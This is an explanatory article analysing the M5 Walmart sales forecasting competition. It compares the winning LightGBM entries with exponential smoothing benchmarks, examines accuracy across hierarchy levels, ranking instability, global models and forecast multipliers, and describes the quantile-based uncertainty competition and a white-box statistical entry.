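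The other two prize winners used fewer models. Masanori Miyahara, who came fourth, trained 40 direct LightGBM models, one for each store in each week of the test period. Alan Lahoud came fifth with seven recursive LightGBM models, one per department. Lahoud then rescaled the forecasts so that each department's average forecast in each store matched its average sales over the previous 28 days. For example, if a department in one store had been selling 500 units a day and the models predicted 480, Lahoud raised all its forecasts by about 4%.

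| Entry | Overall WRMSSE | Total sales | One product, all stores | One product, one store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES_bu (benchmark) | 0.671 | 0.426 | 1.012 | 0.915 |
| 1st: In, 220 LightGBM models | 0.520 | 0.199 | 0.966 | 0.884 |
| 2nd: Anderer, 50 LightGBM models aligned to N-BEATS | 0.528 | 0.186 | 1.023 | 0.907 |
| 3rd: Jeon and Seong, 43 neural networks | 0.536 | 0.236 | 0.950 | 0.875 |
| 4th: Miyahara, 40 LightGBM models | 0.536 | 0.254 | 0.963 | 0.886 |
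| 5th: Lahoud, 7 LightGBM models | 0.536 | 0.213 | 0.995 | 0.897 |

Lahoud's entry used seven models and had an error within about 3% of that of the winner, which used 220, so the number of models explains little of the gap between the entries and the ES_bu benchmark. All five entries trained their models on many series together and produced forecasts for each product in each store that added up to the totals. Ma and Fildes call this a global bottom-up approach.

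Makridakis and colleagues describe M5 as the first M-competition in which all the top methods were purely machine learning. However, they obtained descriptions of only 17 of the top 50 methods, so the claim about the other 33 is an inference. Most of the 17 were LightGBM models trained by store or department. A few also had statistical components. For each series, the 16th-placed entry chose between LightGBM and a Kalman filter, which is a classical statistical method. The 17th-placed entry averaged LightGBM with a regression fitted to many series.

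### Results by level

The table compares the winner with ES_bu at each of M5's 12 equally weighted levels. The last column shows how much of the winner's total gain came from each level, calculated from the differences between the two scores.

| Level | Number of series | ES_bu | Winner | Reduction in error | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 1 | 0.426 | 0.199 | 53% | 12.6% |
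| State | 3 | 0.514 | 0.310 | 40% | 11.3% |
| Store | 10 | 0.580 | 0.400 | 31% | 10.0% |
| Category | 3 | 0.478 | 0.277 | 42% | 11.1% |
| Department | 7 | 0.557 | 0.365 | 34% | 10.6% |
| Category in a state | 9 | 0.577 | 0.390 | 32% | 10.4% |
| Department in a state | 21 | 0.654 | 0.474 | 28% | 10.0% |
| Category in a store | 30 | 0.643 | 0.480 | 25% | 9.0% |
| Department in a store | 70 | 0.728 | 0.573 | 21% | 8.6% |
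| Product, all stores | 3,049 | 1.012 | 0.966 | 5% | 2.5% |
| Product in a state | 9,147 | 0.969 | 0.929 | 4% | 2.2% |
| Product in a store | 30,490 | 0.915 | 0.884 | 3% | 1.7% |

The differences add up to 1.806, and dividing by 12 gives the overall gain of about 0.15. The three product levels contribute 0.046 + 0.040 + 0.031 = 0.117, or 6.5% of the sum, although they contain 42,686 of the 42,840 series. The remaining 93.5% comes from the other 154 series, which are totals. If M5 had scored only the product-store forecasts, the winner's margin over ES_bu would have been 3.4% instead of 22.4%. Petropoulos and colleagues likewise put the winner's advantage at about 3%.

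The other leading entries show the same pattern. On average, the top 50 beat ES_bu by 40% on total sales but by only 3% at the three product levels. Anderer's entry was slightly worse than ES_bu at forecasting a product's sales across all stores. It ranked 48th of the top 50 on product-store series, while the winner ranked 11th. The two best entries on those series, the third-placed neural networks and the sixth-placed entry, both scored 0.875, 4.4% better than ES_bu.

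A gain of 3% or 4% is small, but random variation in sales limits the achievable gain. Suppose a product's daily sales vary randomly and independently around a constant average, with variance *v*. Even a perfect forecast of the average has a mean squared error of *v*. The change from one day to the next has a variance of 2*v*, because both days vary. The RMSSE divides the first figure by the second and takes the square root, so a perfect forecast scores √(*v* ÷ 2*v*), or about 0.71. For such a product, going from 0.915 to a perfect forecast would reduce the error by only 23%. Walmart's products do have some patterns, and nobody knows their lowest achievable score, but it is well above zero. Total sales have a strong weekly cycle that a model can predict, so their scores can fall much lower.

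A store that schedules staff by department can use the 21% improvement at that level, but its shelf orders depend on forecasts at the level shown in the last row. The organisers weighted the levels equally because they had no particular decision in mind.

No entry was best at every level. The team that finished 28th had the most accurate forecasts of total sales, with a score of 0.162. Makridakis and colleagues calculated that a simple average of five entries that each led at one or more levels would have scored 0.510, or 2% better than the winner. However, a retailer could not have known in advance which five to average.

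### Comparisons on individual series

An average weighted by revenue can hide how often one method beats another, so Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, compared methods by the number of series on which each was more accurate. By mean squared error, the winner beat ES_bu on 58.5% of the series, while ES_bu beat all five prize-winning entries on 19.3%. Kolassa, who works for the software company SAP, considers the performance of simple methods in M5 under-appreciated.

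The organisers' rankings partly support Kolassa. When they ranked the top 50 entries and ES_bu on every series and averaged the ranks without weighting them by revenue, the winner dropped to 13th. ES_bu finished ahead of nine of the top 50, including Anderer's entry. Makridakis and colleagues concluded that the prize winners had focused on expensive and fast-selling products, which carried the most weight in the score. That was sensible under the rules, and a retailer may well have the same priorities, but the M5 ranking is a poor guide for someone who cares equally about every product.

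A clearly better method can lose on many individual series by chance, so the 58.5% figure does not mean that exponential smoothing was the better choice for the remaining 41.5%. Suppose a store sells an average of 0.5 units of a product a day, with purchases arriving at random. One method correctly forecasts 0.5 for every day and another forecasts 0.6, which is 20% too high. Expected sales over 28 days are 14 units, but if the store sells 16 or more, the forecast of 0.6 will have the lower squared error. With Poisson demand, this happens about one time in three.

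The 19.3% figure shows that the methods were close on most products, but it does not identify a fifth of the range that a retailer should forecast with exponential smoothing. If six methods were equally accurate and their errors were unrelated, each would come first on about 17% of series. Anderer's entry was hardly a contender by this count, since it beat ES_bu on only 6.7% of series. Kolassa attributes this to the submission containing only whole numbers, which can't match an average of 0.4 units a day. With five contenders left, an equal share would be 20%, close to what ES_bu achieved. The errors were related, however, because the prize winners used similar methods and data. When the winners all missed in the same direction, ES_bu could beat them all at once.

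### The teams that lost to exponential smoothing

Only 415 of the 5,507 teams, or 7.5%, beat ES_bu. Kolassa suggests, as a deliberate provocation, that a team with no other evidence should assume it has roughly a 7.5% chance of outperforming exponential smoothing. This would be a strong argument against investing in machine learning if the entrants resembled the data scientists a retailer might employ and had worked on the problem until they had a finished system.

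Many teams probably did not make a serious attempt. Most made a single submission, and 2,939 submitted only during the practice phase, so they never updated their forecasts with the latest 28 days of sales. Among the 2,568 teams that submitted in the final phase, at most 16% beat ES_bu, assuming all 415 teams that did so were in this group. More than half of all teams did worse than the naive forecast, which had an error 2.6 times that of ES_bu, probably because they submitted a trial run or made a mistake.

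The comparison also slightly favours ES_bu because it was the best of 24 benchmarks on the test data, which nobody could have known beforehand, while each team had to commit to one submission. Makridakis and colleagues calculated that 672 teams, or 12.2%, had made at least one submission that would have beaten ES_bu. This figure favours the teams, because it counts each team's best attempt in hindsight, and teams that made more submissions had more chances to beat ES_bu by luck.

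Kolassa acknowledges that teams may have lost interest after their first entry, but he argues that the result still shows that beating exponential smoothing takes more work than connecting standard machine learning tools. That weaker conclusion is well supported. The 7.5% figure is little evidence of how a capable team would do if it kept working, but it is a good reason to test any new system against exponential smoothing before buying it. Kolassa also suspects that Walmart's steady prices made the benchmark unusually hard to beat.

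### Choosing which forecast to submit

257 teams (672 minus 415) had a submission that beat ES_bu but chose another one. Retailers also have to choose a model before they know next month's sales, so they rely on *validation*, which means holding back some recent data, forecasting it with each candidate and comparing the errors. Makridakis and colleagues think misleading validation scores probably explain many of the teams' wrong choices.

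The public leaderboard covered a single 28-day period, and a setting that suited that period could fail in the next. For example, once the sales were known, Anderer and Li found that the best value of Anderer's multiplier for the practice period would have been 1.16, whereas Anderer had come second using 0.95 for the test period. They report that the best values for the two periods lay in different ranges. A team that kept the setting with the best leaderboard score could therefore have forecast too much for nearly every product.

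The leaderboard also rewarded risk-taking. Kolassa points out that finishing 20th instead of 50th hardly matters to a Kaggle entrant, but finishing in the top ten does. This encourages teams to submit more variable forecasts with a small chance of doing very well. A retailer that restocks every week would usually prefer a method that is reliably good.

The first four prize winners all checked their models on at least four separate 28-day periods. The overall winner chose to combine recursive and direct models after looking at both the average error and how much it varied between periods. This fits the evidence that one month is too short for choosing between good methods, but it doesn't prove that careful validation was why they won, since there is no comparable record of what most losing teams did.

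Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, ranked the top 50 methods on the first 14 days of the test period and again on the last 14 to measure how much the ranking depended on the period. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.14, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship, so doing well in the first fortnight gave no indication of doing well in the second. Part of the change may be because some methods are better at short horizons and others at longer ones. For product-store series alone, the correlation was 0.74, which suggests that most of the instability came from the totals.

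A further experiment points to the same cause. Entrants had debated the use of "magic" multipliers, constants that scale all of a model's forecasts up or down. Hewamalage and colleagues gave each method the multiplier that would have worked best in hindsight, then ranked the methods again. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.98 at product-store level but only 0.62 for total sales. The ranking on total sales therefore depended heavily on whether a team had correctly guessed the overall level of sales for that month, since a single multiplier could correct an error in that guess.

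The order of the prize winners was also unstable. Hewamalage and colleagues randomly split the product-store series into two halves, scored the methods on each half and repeated this 76 times. The top five's rankings on the two halves had an average correlation of 0.29. For *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners* (2022), Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues interviewed seven leading forecasters about M5. Some of them thought luck had helped the student win, and one said the top three or four methods were so close that different random starting values might have produced another winner.

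Luck is less likely to explain the gap between the leading entries and ES_bu. The winner scored 0.520 and the 50th-placed team 0.576, while ES_bu scored 0.671. Hewamalage and colleagues expect decision trees as a family to do well again on similar data, although the exact ranking would probably change.

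## What produced the gap in M5

The winner's LightGBM models had an error 22.4% lower than ES_bu's, but the two methods differed in so many ways that the comparison can't show where the gain came from. If it came from data on holidays and prices, a retailer could add that data to the exponential smoothing it already uses. If it came from training on many series, a global linear regression might be enough. The retailer would need LightGBM only if the gain came from the trees themselves. Other benchmarks in M5 suggest that holidays and food-benefit days could account for between a quarter and 60% of the gap. The evidence on the other possible sources is less direct.

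### Too many differences at once

| | ES_bu | Winning entry |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Past sales | Past sales, prices, events, calendar, product and department labels |
| Training data for each model | One product-store series | Hundreds or thousands of series from one store |
| Form | Weighted average of past sales, with optional trend and seasonality | Decision trees |
| Forecasts averaged for each series | 1 | 6 |
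| Basis for choosing the model | Fit to past data, with a penalty for extra parameters | Errors on four earlier 28-day periods |

ES_bu had no data on holidays such as Memorial Day or on price changes, so part of its deficit reflects missing information rather than a weakness of exponential smoothing itself. The second- and fifth-placed entries also rescaled their product forecasts to match higher-level figures, which further complicates the comparison.

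Bojer (2022), in *Understanding machine learning-based forecasting methods*, divides a machine learning method into 13 components, from the treatment of outliers to final adjustments. The algorithm, such as LightGBM, is only part of one component. Many M5 teams used LightGBM or neural networks with very different results, which Bojer takes to suggest that the model itself does not explain the differences in performance. This reasoning explains well why some LightGBM entries beat others. It explains less well why the best ones beat exponential smoothing, since tree-based models could be necessary for a good score without being sufficient.

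Bojer recommends testing M5 methods by *ablation*, which means removing or replacing one component at a time and measuring how much the error changes. The paper does not run these tests.

### Why the gain was in the totals

Nearly all of the winner's advantage came from forecasts of totals, which narrows the possible causes. Suppose a store sells 1,000 products, each averaging one unit a day, and purchases arrive independently and at random. A holiday raises demand for every product by 10%, and the model fails to predict the increase. The typical error for a single product rises by only about 0.5%, because the missed 0.1 units are small compared with random variation of about one unit. For the store's total, the missed demand is 100 units and the random variation is about 33, so the typical error more than triples.

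The model components that mattered most in M5 must therefore have corrected errors that many series shared, such as those from missing a weekly cycle, a holiday or a general rise in sales. Learning how shoppers respond to the price of one shampoo may help a retailer order that shampoo, but it does not correct a shared error.

### Seasonality, holidays and food benefits

Some of the 24 benchmarks form pairs that differ mainly in one respect. The table gives their overall WRMSSE and the change in error at the top and bottom of the hierarchy, calculated from the scores in Makridakis and colleagues' preprint.

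| Change to the method | WRMSSE before and after | Overall | Total sales | Product in a store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential smoothing replaced by ES_bu, which can include a weekly cycle | 0.969 → 0.671 | −31% | −54% | −2% |
| Events and food benefits added to top-down exponential smoothing | 0.720 → 0.679 | −6% | −26% | +0.2% |
| Events and food benefits added to top-down ARIMA | 0.796 → 0.691 | −13% | −39% | +0.2% |
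| One network per series replaced by one for all series | 0.977 → 0.961 | −2% | −1% | −2% |
| One random forest per series replaced by one for all series | 1.010 → 1.065 | +5% | +11% | −1% |
| ES_bu averaged with top-down exponential smoothing | 0.671 → 0.682 | +2% | +4% | −1% |

Modeling the weekly cycle improved accuracy about twice as much as everything else the winner added. ES_bu, an exponential smoothing benchmark that models the cycle, closed about two thirds of the gap between the winner and Croston's method, which ignores the day of the week. Makridakis and colleagues call seasonality the most critical factor for overall performance, but they base this on comparing exponential smoothing benchmarks, including ES_bu, with Croston's method.

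Failure to detect the weekly cycle was probably not ES_bu's main weakness. ES_bu might have handled the cycle badly because it had to detect it separately in thousands of noisy series. But top-down exponential smoothing had one model for total sales, where the cycle is obvious, and its error on that series was higher, at 0.470 compared with 0.426 for ES_bu.

The two pairs with added events are more informative. The organisers gave each model two extra variables. One was the number of states (zero to three) whose stores accepted SNAP food benefits that day, and the other was whether the day had a special event. Each model forecast total sales, which the organisers then divided among the products in proportion to their sales over the previous 28 days.

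No benchmark combined ES_bu with these variables. If they had reduced its error by 6%, as they did for top-down exponential smoothing, ES_bu would have scored about 0.633 and closed a quarter of the gap to the winner. A 13% reduction, as with ARIMA, would have closed nearly 60% of the gap. The 13% figure is probably too high for ES_bu, because ARIMA without the variables was less accurate than exponential smoothing and had more room to improve. With the variables, the two methods scored almost the same.

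The variables were crude, however. The test month included Memorial Day and the NBA finals, and a single yes-or-no variable gives both the same effect. Because the total is divided by fixed shares, a food-benefit day also raises the forecasts for food and hobbies by the same percentage. This may be why the variables did not improve the forecasts for individual products. The benchmarks also left out prices, which Masanori Miyahara, who finished fourth, and other top teams found important. More detailed data might have closed more of the gap, but even on total sales, where the two variables helped most, exponential smoothing scored 0.350 and the winner 0.199.

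### Networks and forests that did worse than exponential smoothing

The organisers also tested local and global versions of two machine learning methods, neural networks and random forests. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the data. The four versions scored between 0.96 and 1.07, so even the best had an error 43% higher than ES_bu's.

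All four methods forecast mainly from the last 14 days of sales. The global versions also received two figures describing how irregular each series was. None received the day of the week, events, prices or product labels. For individual products in individual stores, the four methods' errors were within about 3% of ES_bu's. For total sales, their errors were at least twice ES_bu's and close to those of simple exponential smoothing, which has no weekly cycle. The networks and forests seem to have largely missed that cycle, even though each 14-day window contained every weekday twice.

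The winning method and the organisers' global random forest both used many trees and trained on many series, but the forest's error was about twice as large. Flexible models and cross-learning are not enough without good inputs and careful training.

However, these benchmarks are a poor test of cross-learning. For the global versions, the organisers sampled only three 14-day windows from each series, out of as many as 1,900, which gave each global model about 91,000 training examples. The small gain for networks and the loss for forests come from that sample and those inputs, so they don't show what the winner gained by training on every series in a store.

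### Practical advantages of trees

*Forecasting with trees* (Januschowski, Wang and colleagues, 2021) attributes the success of LightGBM largely to mature software that works well without modification. One team finished 59th with LightGBM and very little work on the inputs. LightGBM accepts missing values and product categories directly, and rescaling an input doesn't affect its trees, whereas neural networks are often sensitive to scale. It also trains quickly, which left teams more time to improve their inputs and validation. Januschowski and most of his co-authors had expected neural networks to do best because of their experience working at Amazon.

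LightGBM also had a built-in Tweedie loss, which suits sales with many zeros. The forecasting software for neural networks lacked one, so the third-placed team had to write its own Tweedie loss.

Januschowski and colleagues also ran something close to an ablation on M5's product-store series. They forecast nine quantiles with DeepAR, a neural network that predicts a probability distribution, and measured average quantile loss (lower is better). With its default distribution, the Student's t, DeepAR scored 0.440. The winner of M5's separate competition for quantile forecasts, which also used LightGBM, scored 0.336. Switching DeepAR to the negative binomial, a distribution for counts, reduced its loss to 0.347 and closed about nine tenths of the gap. Most of the winner's advantage over default DeepAR therefore came from the choice of distribution rather than the use of trees. The experiment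 covered quantile forecasts for individual products, so the fraction may differ for the point forecasts of totals that decided the accuracy competition.

### Splitting by store and combining models

Nasios and Vogklis (2023), in *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting*, compared the parts of their entry, which finished 21st. They trained one LightGBM model on all stores, ten LightGBM models on one store each, and two groups of neural networks, then took a weighted average of the forecasts. The table shows each part's WRMSSE in the three validation months.

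| Model | 25 May–21 June 2015 | 28 March–24 April 2016 | 25 April–22 May 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LightGBM model for all stores | 0.661 | 0.671 | 0.470 |
| One LightGBM model per store | 0.652 | 0.641 | 0.474 |
| First group of networks | 0.746 | 0.577 | 0.715 |
| Second group of networks | 0.681 | 0.631 | 0.687 |
| Weighted average | 0.598 | 0.519 | 0.531 |

Training by store instead of on all stores reduced the error by 1% to 4% in two of the months and slightly increased it in the other. Combining trees and networks helped more in the first two months, when the average was 8% and 10% better than the best single component. In the last month it was 13% worse than LightGBM alone, but that month's figures are doubtful because the training period listed in the paper overlaps with the days to be forecast. If that is not a misprint, the models were trained on most of the days they had to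 forecast. Nasios and Vogklis also tuned their models on these three months, so the scores probably overstate the models' accuracy a little. The entry scored 0.557 in the actual test.

Makridakis and colleagues list the value of combining forecasts among their main findings, citing the average of exponential smoothing and ARIMA. That average ranked better than either method when they compared the benchmarks on every series. But its WRMSSE was 0.723, worse than the 0.671 of exponential smoothing alone (ES_bu), because ARIMA fitted to each series scored 0.908. Averaging helps when the methods are about equally accurate and make different errors.

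At the product-store level, averaging ES_bu with top-down exponential smoothing reduced the error from 0.915 to 0.905, compared with 0.884 for the winner. A retailer that only needed forecasts for restocking shelves could therefore have got about a third of the winner's small gain by averaging two versions of exponential smoothing, without machine learning or extra data.

### The theory of training on many series

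Montero-Manso and Hyndman's proof that one global function can reproduce any set of local forecasts shows that pooling need not cost accuracy. A second result in the same paper gives a reason why pooling might improve it. Any method that chooses among many candidate models risks picking one that fits the noise in past data. The result sets a limit on how much worse the average error can be on new data. With a probability of at least 1 − δ:

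local: new error < past error + √[(log(|H₁| × |H₂| × … × |H_K|) + log(2/δ)) ÷ 2NK]

global: new error < past error + √[(log|J| + log(2/δ)) ÷ 2NK]

K is the number of series and N is the effective number of observations in each. |H₁| is the number of functions the local method can choose from for the first series, and |J| is the number the global method can choose from for all the series. Errors are on a scale from 0 to 1.

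Suppose a retailer has 1,000 products with 100 effective observations each, and sets δ at 0.05. A local method that picks one of three models for each product has 3¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations to choose from, and the square root is 0.074. For a global method that picks one of a million functions for all the products, the square root is 0.009. With 10,000 products, the global figure falls to 0.003, but the local figure is still 0.074 because each new product adds another choice as well as more data.

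A global method can therefore be much more flexible than any single local model. It can use more inputs, a longer memory or a non-linear form, or it can divide the series into groups with a model for each. Montero-Manso and Hyndman tested the last option by splitting M4's monthly series into ten groups at random. Ten linear models, one for each group, were more accurate than one model for all the series, although the series in each group had nothing special in common. The M5 winner's separate models for each store may likewise have helped by adding flexibility, even if the stores didn't differ much.

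The formulas give worst-case limits, and a method with a better limit can still forecast worse. They are also derived for independent series, whereas Walmart's 30,490 series were highly correlated and so contain less evidence than the same number of independent series would. The predicted pattern did appear in data from M1, M3, M4 and a tourism competition, where local methods fitted the past better than global ones but their accuracy fell more on new data.

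The theory fits M5's results less well. It concerns the average error on individual series, where the winner's advantage was only about 3%. The error a local model makes by fitting noise in one product's history should be largely unrelated to the errors on other products, so these errors should mostly cancel when the forecasts are added together. The winner's advantage was largest on the totals, so avoiding this kind of overfitting is unlikely to be the main explanation.

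### When a global model can be linear

This theory applies to linear models as well as to trees and neural networks. On M1's 617 monthly series, Montero-Manso and Hyndman found that a single linear regression, fitted across all the series with the last 25 months as inputs, was more accurate than exponential smoothing or ARIMA fitted to each series. The regression had 25 coefficients, while the ARIMA models needed about 1,600 parameters in total. On M3's monthly series, however, the global regression was less accurate than the local methods. A global neural network came close to them, and boosted trees with mostly default settings did worse than the regression.

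Montero-Manso and Hyndman's closest test to retail used weekly profits for 115,704 product series from the retailer Dominick's. Global linear regression beat the local methods by a wide margin, even with a very short memory, and a longer memory did not help as it had elsewhere. They say they have no good explanation. The size of the margin may be misleading because their score was based on absolute error, which can reward forecasts that are too low when a series contains many zeros.

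Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2020), in *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*, studied the question with artificial data whose true pattern they knew. They generated series from linear and non-linear formulas, varied their length and similarity, and compared local models with global regression, LightGBM and neural networks. The table gives some of the average percentage errors (sMAPE).

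| Simulated series | Global linear regression | Global LightGBM | Local linear models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, same formula, 18 observations each | 17.71 | 19.25 | 19.53 |
| Linear, same formula, 180 observations each | 21.07 | 21.72 | 21.22 |
| Linear, different coefficients for each series | 21.72 | 21.85 | 19.95 |
| Non-linear (chaotic logistic map), same formula, long series | 52.46 | 46.80 | 52.65 |

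Global regression performed best when the series were short, similar and linear. With ten times as many observations, the local models did nearly as well, and when each series had its own coefficients they did better. LightGBM had a clear advantage only when the underlying pattern was non-linear. Neural networks did better than global regression on linear series with different coefficients, but worse than the local models when the histories were long enough.

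Hewamalage and colleagues also mixed several non-linear patterns in one dataset and gave the models a label for each series' group. The labels improved LightGBM and the networks but did not improve the linear regression. A label in a regression normally just adds a constant to the forecast, whereas a tree can split on the label and then use past sales differently for each group. M5's store and department labels could have helped LightGBM in the same way.

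It is hard to say which of these cases M5 resembles most. Its histories covered more than five years, which favours local models, but about 68% of the daily sales figures were zeros, so each history contained less information than its length suggests. The products also differed from one another, and nobody knows how non-linear their demand was. The simulations left out prices and holidays, where non-linear effects may matter most in retail.

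One successful M5 entry used a simpler global model. The team in 17th place gave equal weight to LightGBM and a pooled regression, and its error was 17.7% lower than ES_bu's. Makridakis and colleagues do not report separate scores for the two models, so the regression may have contributed a lot or merely done little harm. *The cost of ensembling* (2025) trains eight global models on the M5 data and includes a five-model ensemble of linear regression, XGBoost, LightGBM and two neural networks. Isolating the value of the trees would require training a global regression and LightGBM on the same inputs and series, then scoring each alone.

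### Multipliers: skill or a favourable month

Matthias Anderer and Alan Lahoud, who finished second and fifth, adjusted their forecasts to get the overall level of sales right. Makridakis and colleagues list the benefit of such adjustments among M5's new findings but say its actual value needs further investigation. The finding rests on two entries in one month, and the organisers do not report what either would have scored without its adjustment. The winner made no such adjustment and scored 0.199 on total sales, between Anderer's 0.186 and Lahoud's 0.213.

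Multiplying every forecast by the same number can affect the error on totals much more than the error on single products. In a store with 1,000 products that each sell one unit a day on average, forecasts that are all 5% too low increase the typical error on one product by about 0.1%, but they raise the error on the store's total from 32 units to 59. Multiplying every forecast by 1.05 would correct this, but if the forecasts had already been right, it would make them 5% too high and cause a similar error in the total.

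Lahoud's rescaling to the previous 28 days' sales followed a fixed rule, so a retailer could apply it every month without judgement. It is in effect a moving average added to LightGBM, so it should work when next month resembles last month, but in January it would carry December's Christmas sales forward.

Anderer instead chose multipliers to match a neural network's forecast of total sales. The values that worked in the test month would have been far too low a month earlier, so they don't reflect a lasting property of Walmart's sales. The procedure could still be useful if the network reliably predicts total sales, but one good month is little evidence that it does.

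Forecasters disagree about whether good models need such corrections. Nasios and Vogklis write that validating on several months removed the need for any external adjustment in their entry. Januschowski and colleagues see systematic corrections as a sign of a flaw that should be fixed in the model itself, but admit that such corrections are surprisingly hard to beat in practice. To show that an adjustment reflects skill, a forecaster would have to set the rule in advance, apply it over many months that include Christmas and other turning points, and compare the results with the unadjusted forecasts.

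## The M5 uncertainty competition and a white-box entry

The second half of M5, the uncertainty competition, used the same Walmart sales but required quantile forecasts instead of point forecasts. The winning entry again used LightGBM and scored about 25% better than the best benchmark. For individual products in individual stores, however, the best of the 909 entries was a hand-built statistical model that used exponential smoothing and finished sixth overall.

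### Why restocking needs quantiles

Suppose a store earns £3 on each sandwich it sells and loses £1 on each one it throws away. An extra sandwich is worth stocking as long as the chance of selling it is above 1 ÷ (3 + 1), or 25%. The store should therefore stock up to the 75% quantile of demand. In general, the right quantile is

profit lost per missing unit ÷ (profit lost per missing unit + cost per leftover unit)

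At the 75% quantile, the pinball loss has the same three-to-one ratio, so a forecast with a lower pinball loss also costs this store less. Because shampoo doesn't spoil, a leftover bottle costs much less than a leftover sandwich, so the store will aim for a higher quantile. The 97.5% quantile is right when being one bottle short costs 39 times as much as having one too many.

### Nine quantiles for every series

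Teams had to forecast nine quantiles for each series and day: 0.5%, 2.5%, 16.5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 83.5%, 97.5% and 99.5% (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, *The M5 uncertainty competition*, 2021). The 50% quantile is the median. The other eight form the bounds of four intervals that should contain 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% of outcomes. With 42,840 series and 28 days, each team had to forecast about 10.8 million numbers.

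Unlike the point forecasts in the accuracy competition, quantiles for single stores do not add up to the quantile for the chain, because stores rarely all have their busiest day at once. Suppose each of ten stores sells an average of one bottle a day, with purchases arriving independently and at random. The 97.5% quantile is 3 bottles in each store, but for the ten stores together it is 17, not the sum of 30. Teams therefore had to submit separate quantiles for every level of the hierarchy.

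The score was the weighted scaled pinball loss (WSPL), for which lower is better. For one series and one quantile, the calculation is

scaled pinball loss = average pinball loss over the 28 days ÷ average absolute day-to-day change in past sales

Suppose a product's sales usually change by 2 units from one day to the next and the 97.5% forecast is 7. If the store sells 9, the pinball loss is 0.975 × 2 = 1.95, or 0.975 after dividing by the usual change of 2. If it sells 3, the loss is 0.025 × 4 = 0.1, or 0.05 after the same scaling. The organisers averaged the scaled losses across the nine quantiles, then weighted the series and levels as in the accuracy competition.

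The middle quantiles account for most of this average. In the sixth-placed entry, the five from 16.5% to 83.5% made up 89% of the total loss, while the 97.5% and 99.5% quantiles together made up about 5%. A store that wants to run out of stock only rarely depends on those two upper quantiles, so the M5 ranking is weak evidence about the forecasts such a store needs most.

### The winning entries

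David Lainder and Russell Wolfinger won with a score of 0.154. They trained LightGBM to forecast quantiles and used data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the sales histories to the training data. In *Forecasting with gradient boosted trees* (2022), they warn that boosted trees overfit easily when the patterns in a series change over time, and give guidance on augmentation, tuning and validation.

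The team GoodsForecast came second with 0.159, and the statistical model came sixth with 0.162. The statistical model's published margins over the benchmarks imply that ARIMA scored about 0.205 and exponential smoothing about 0.206. The winner therefore beat ARIMA by about 25%, while GoodsForecast beat it by about 22% and the statistical model beat it by about 21%.

The margins were smaller at product-store level, where Ziel (2021), in *M5 Competition Uncertainty*, puts the best entries' advantage over ARIMA at about 12%. That is still well above the 4.4% by which the best point forecasts beat exponential smoothing at the same level. Part of the difference may come from the benchmarks, which used a normal distribution that does not suit small whole numbers.

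Nasios and Vogklis, who came third, used the forecast from their blend of LightGBM and neural networks as the median and multiplied it by a fixed factor for each quantile and aggregation level. For total sales, the factor for the 97.5% quantile was 1.078, so a forecast of 40,000 units gave a quantile of 43,120. For one product in one store, the factor was 3.548, so a forecast of 2 units gave a quantile of 7.1.

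A single factor treats steady and erratic products alike. At product-store level, Nasios and Vogklis therefore gave the factors only 20% of the weight for the eight quantiles other than the median, and gave the other 80% to quantiles of each product's own sales over the last year and the last few weeks. They credit these corrections, along with a smaller one for products within a state, with moving them into the prize positions. For the quantiles that matter for shelf stock, a prize-winning machine learning entry thus relied mainly on figures simple enough to calculate in a spreadsheet. Nasios and Vogklis chose the factors and weights on a single 28-day period, so a different mix might work better in other months.

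Machine learning models built for point forecasts can also produce good quantiles in other ways. Januschowski and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which a general technique for making tree models' forecasts probabilistic made the accuracy competition's winning method highly competitive in the uncertainty competition.

### How the white-box model works

*A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (De Rezende, Egert and colleagues, 2021) describes the sixth-placed entry. ISSM stands for innovation state space model, a family of models that includes exponential smoothing. De Rezende and colleagues call their version white-box because each parameter has a meaning that a person can check, such as how much Saturday sales exceed the average.

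The model starts with calendar multipliers for each department in each store. The Tuesday multiplier, for example, is the department's average sales on Tuesdays divided by its average on all days. The team did the same for months and for the days of the month when food benefits raise sales. Events such as Easter and the Super Bowl had their own multipliers. When two events fell on the same day, the team used only the one with the larger past effect. The team then multiplied all these figures together to get one multiplier per day for every item in that department and store. They used departments because their sales show these cycles more clearly than a single item's.

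Each product then has its own level, which the model updates by simple exponential smoothing after removing the calendar effect:

expected sales = level × multiplier

new level = α × (actual sales ÷ multiplier) + (1 − α) × old level

Expected sales are an average, so the model also needs a distribution around them. A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, but Ziel found that almost all of M5's product-store series vary more than that. De Rezende and colleagues used the negative binomial distribution, which has a second parameter, θ (theta), for the extra variation:

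variance = expected sales × (1 + θ)

For each series, the team estimated α, θ and the level at the end of the history by *grid search*. They tried many combinations of values and kept the one that gave the recorded sales the highest probability.

### One day's forecast and update

The numbers in this example are invented. A store in California sells tinned soup, and tomorrow is the first Saturday in May. The soup's level is 1.6 tins a day. The multipliers are 1.25 for Saturday, 0.8 for May and 1.25 for a food-benefit day, which multiply to 1.25. Expected sales are 1.6 × 1.25 = 2 tins.

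If θ is 1, the variance is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. The table compares the resulting quantiles with those from two other distributions that have the same mean.

| Distribution | 2.5% | 50% | 83.5% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial, variance 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Poisson, variance 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Normal, variance 4 | −1.9 | 2 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 7.2 |

To have enough soup on 97.5% of such days, a store would stock 7 tins under the negative binomial and 5 under the Poisson. The normal distribution gives fractions of a tin and, at the low end, negative sales.

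Suppose the store sells 5 tins on Saturday. Dividing by Saturday's multiplier gives 5 ÷ 1.25 = 4. If α is 0.1, the new level is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.84. If Sunday's combined multiplier is 1.2, the expected sales for Sunday are 1.84 × 1.2 ≈ 2.21 tins. If the store had sold exactly 2 tins on Saturday, the level would have stayed at 1.6, because that was the forecast.

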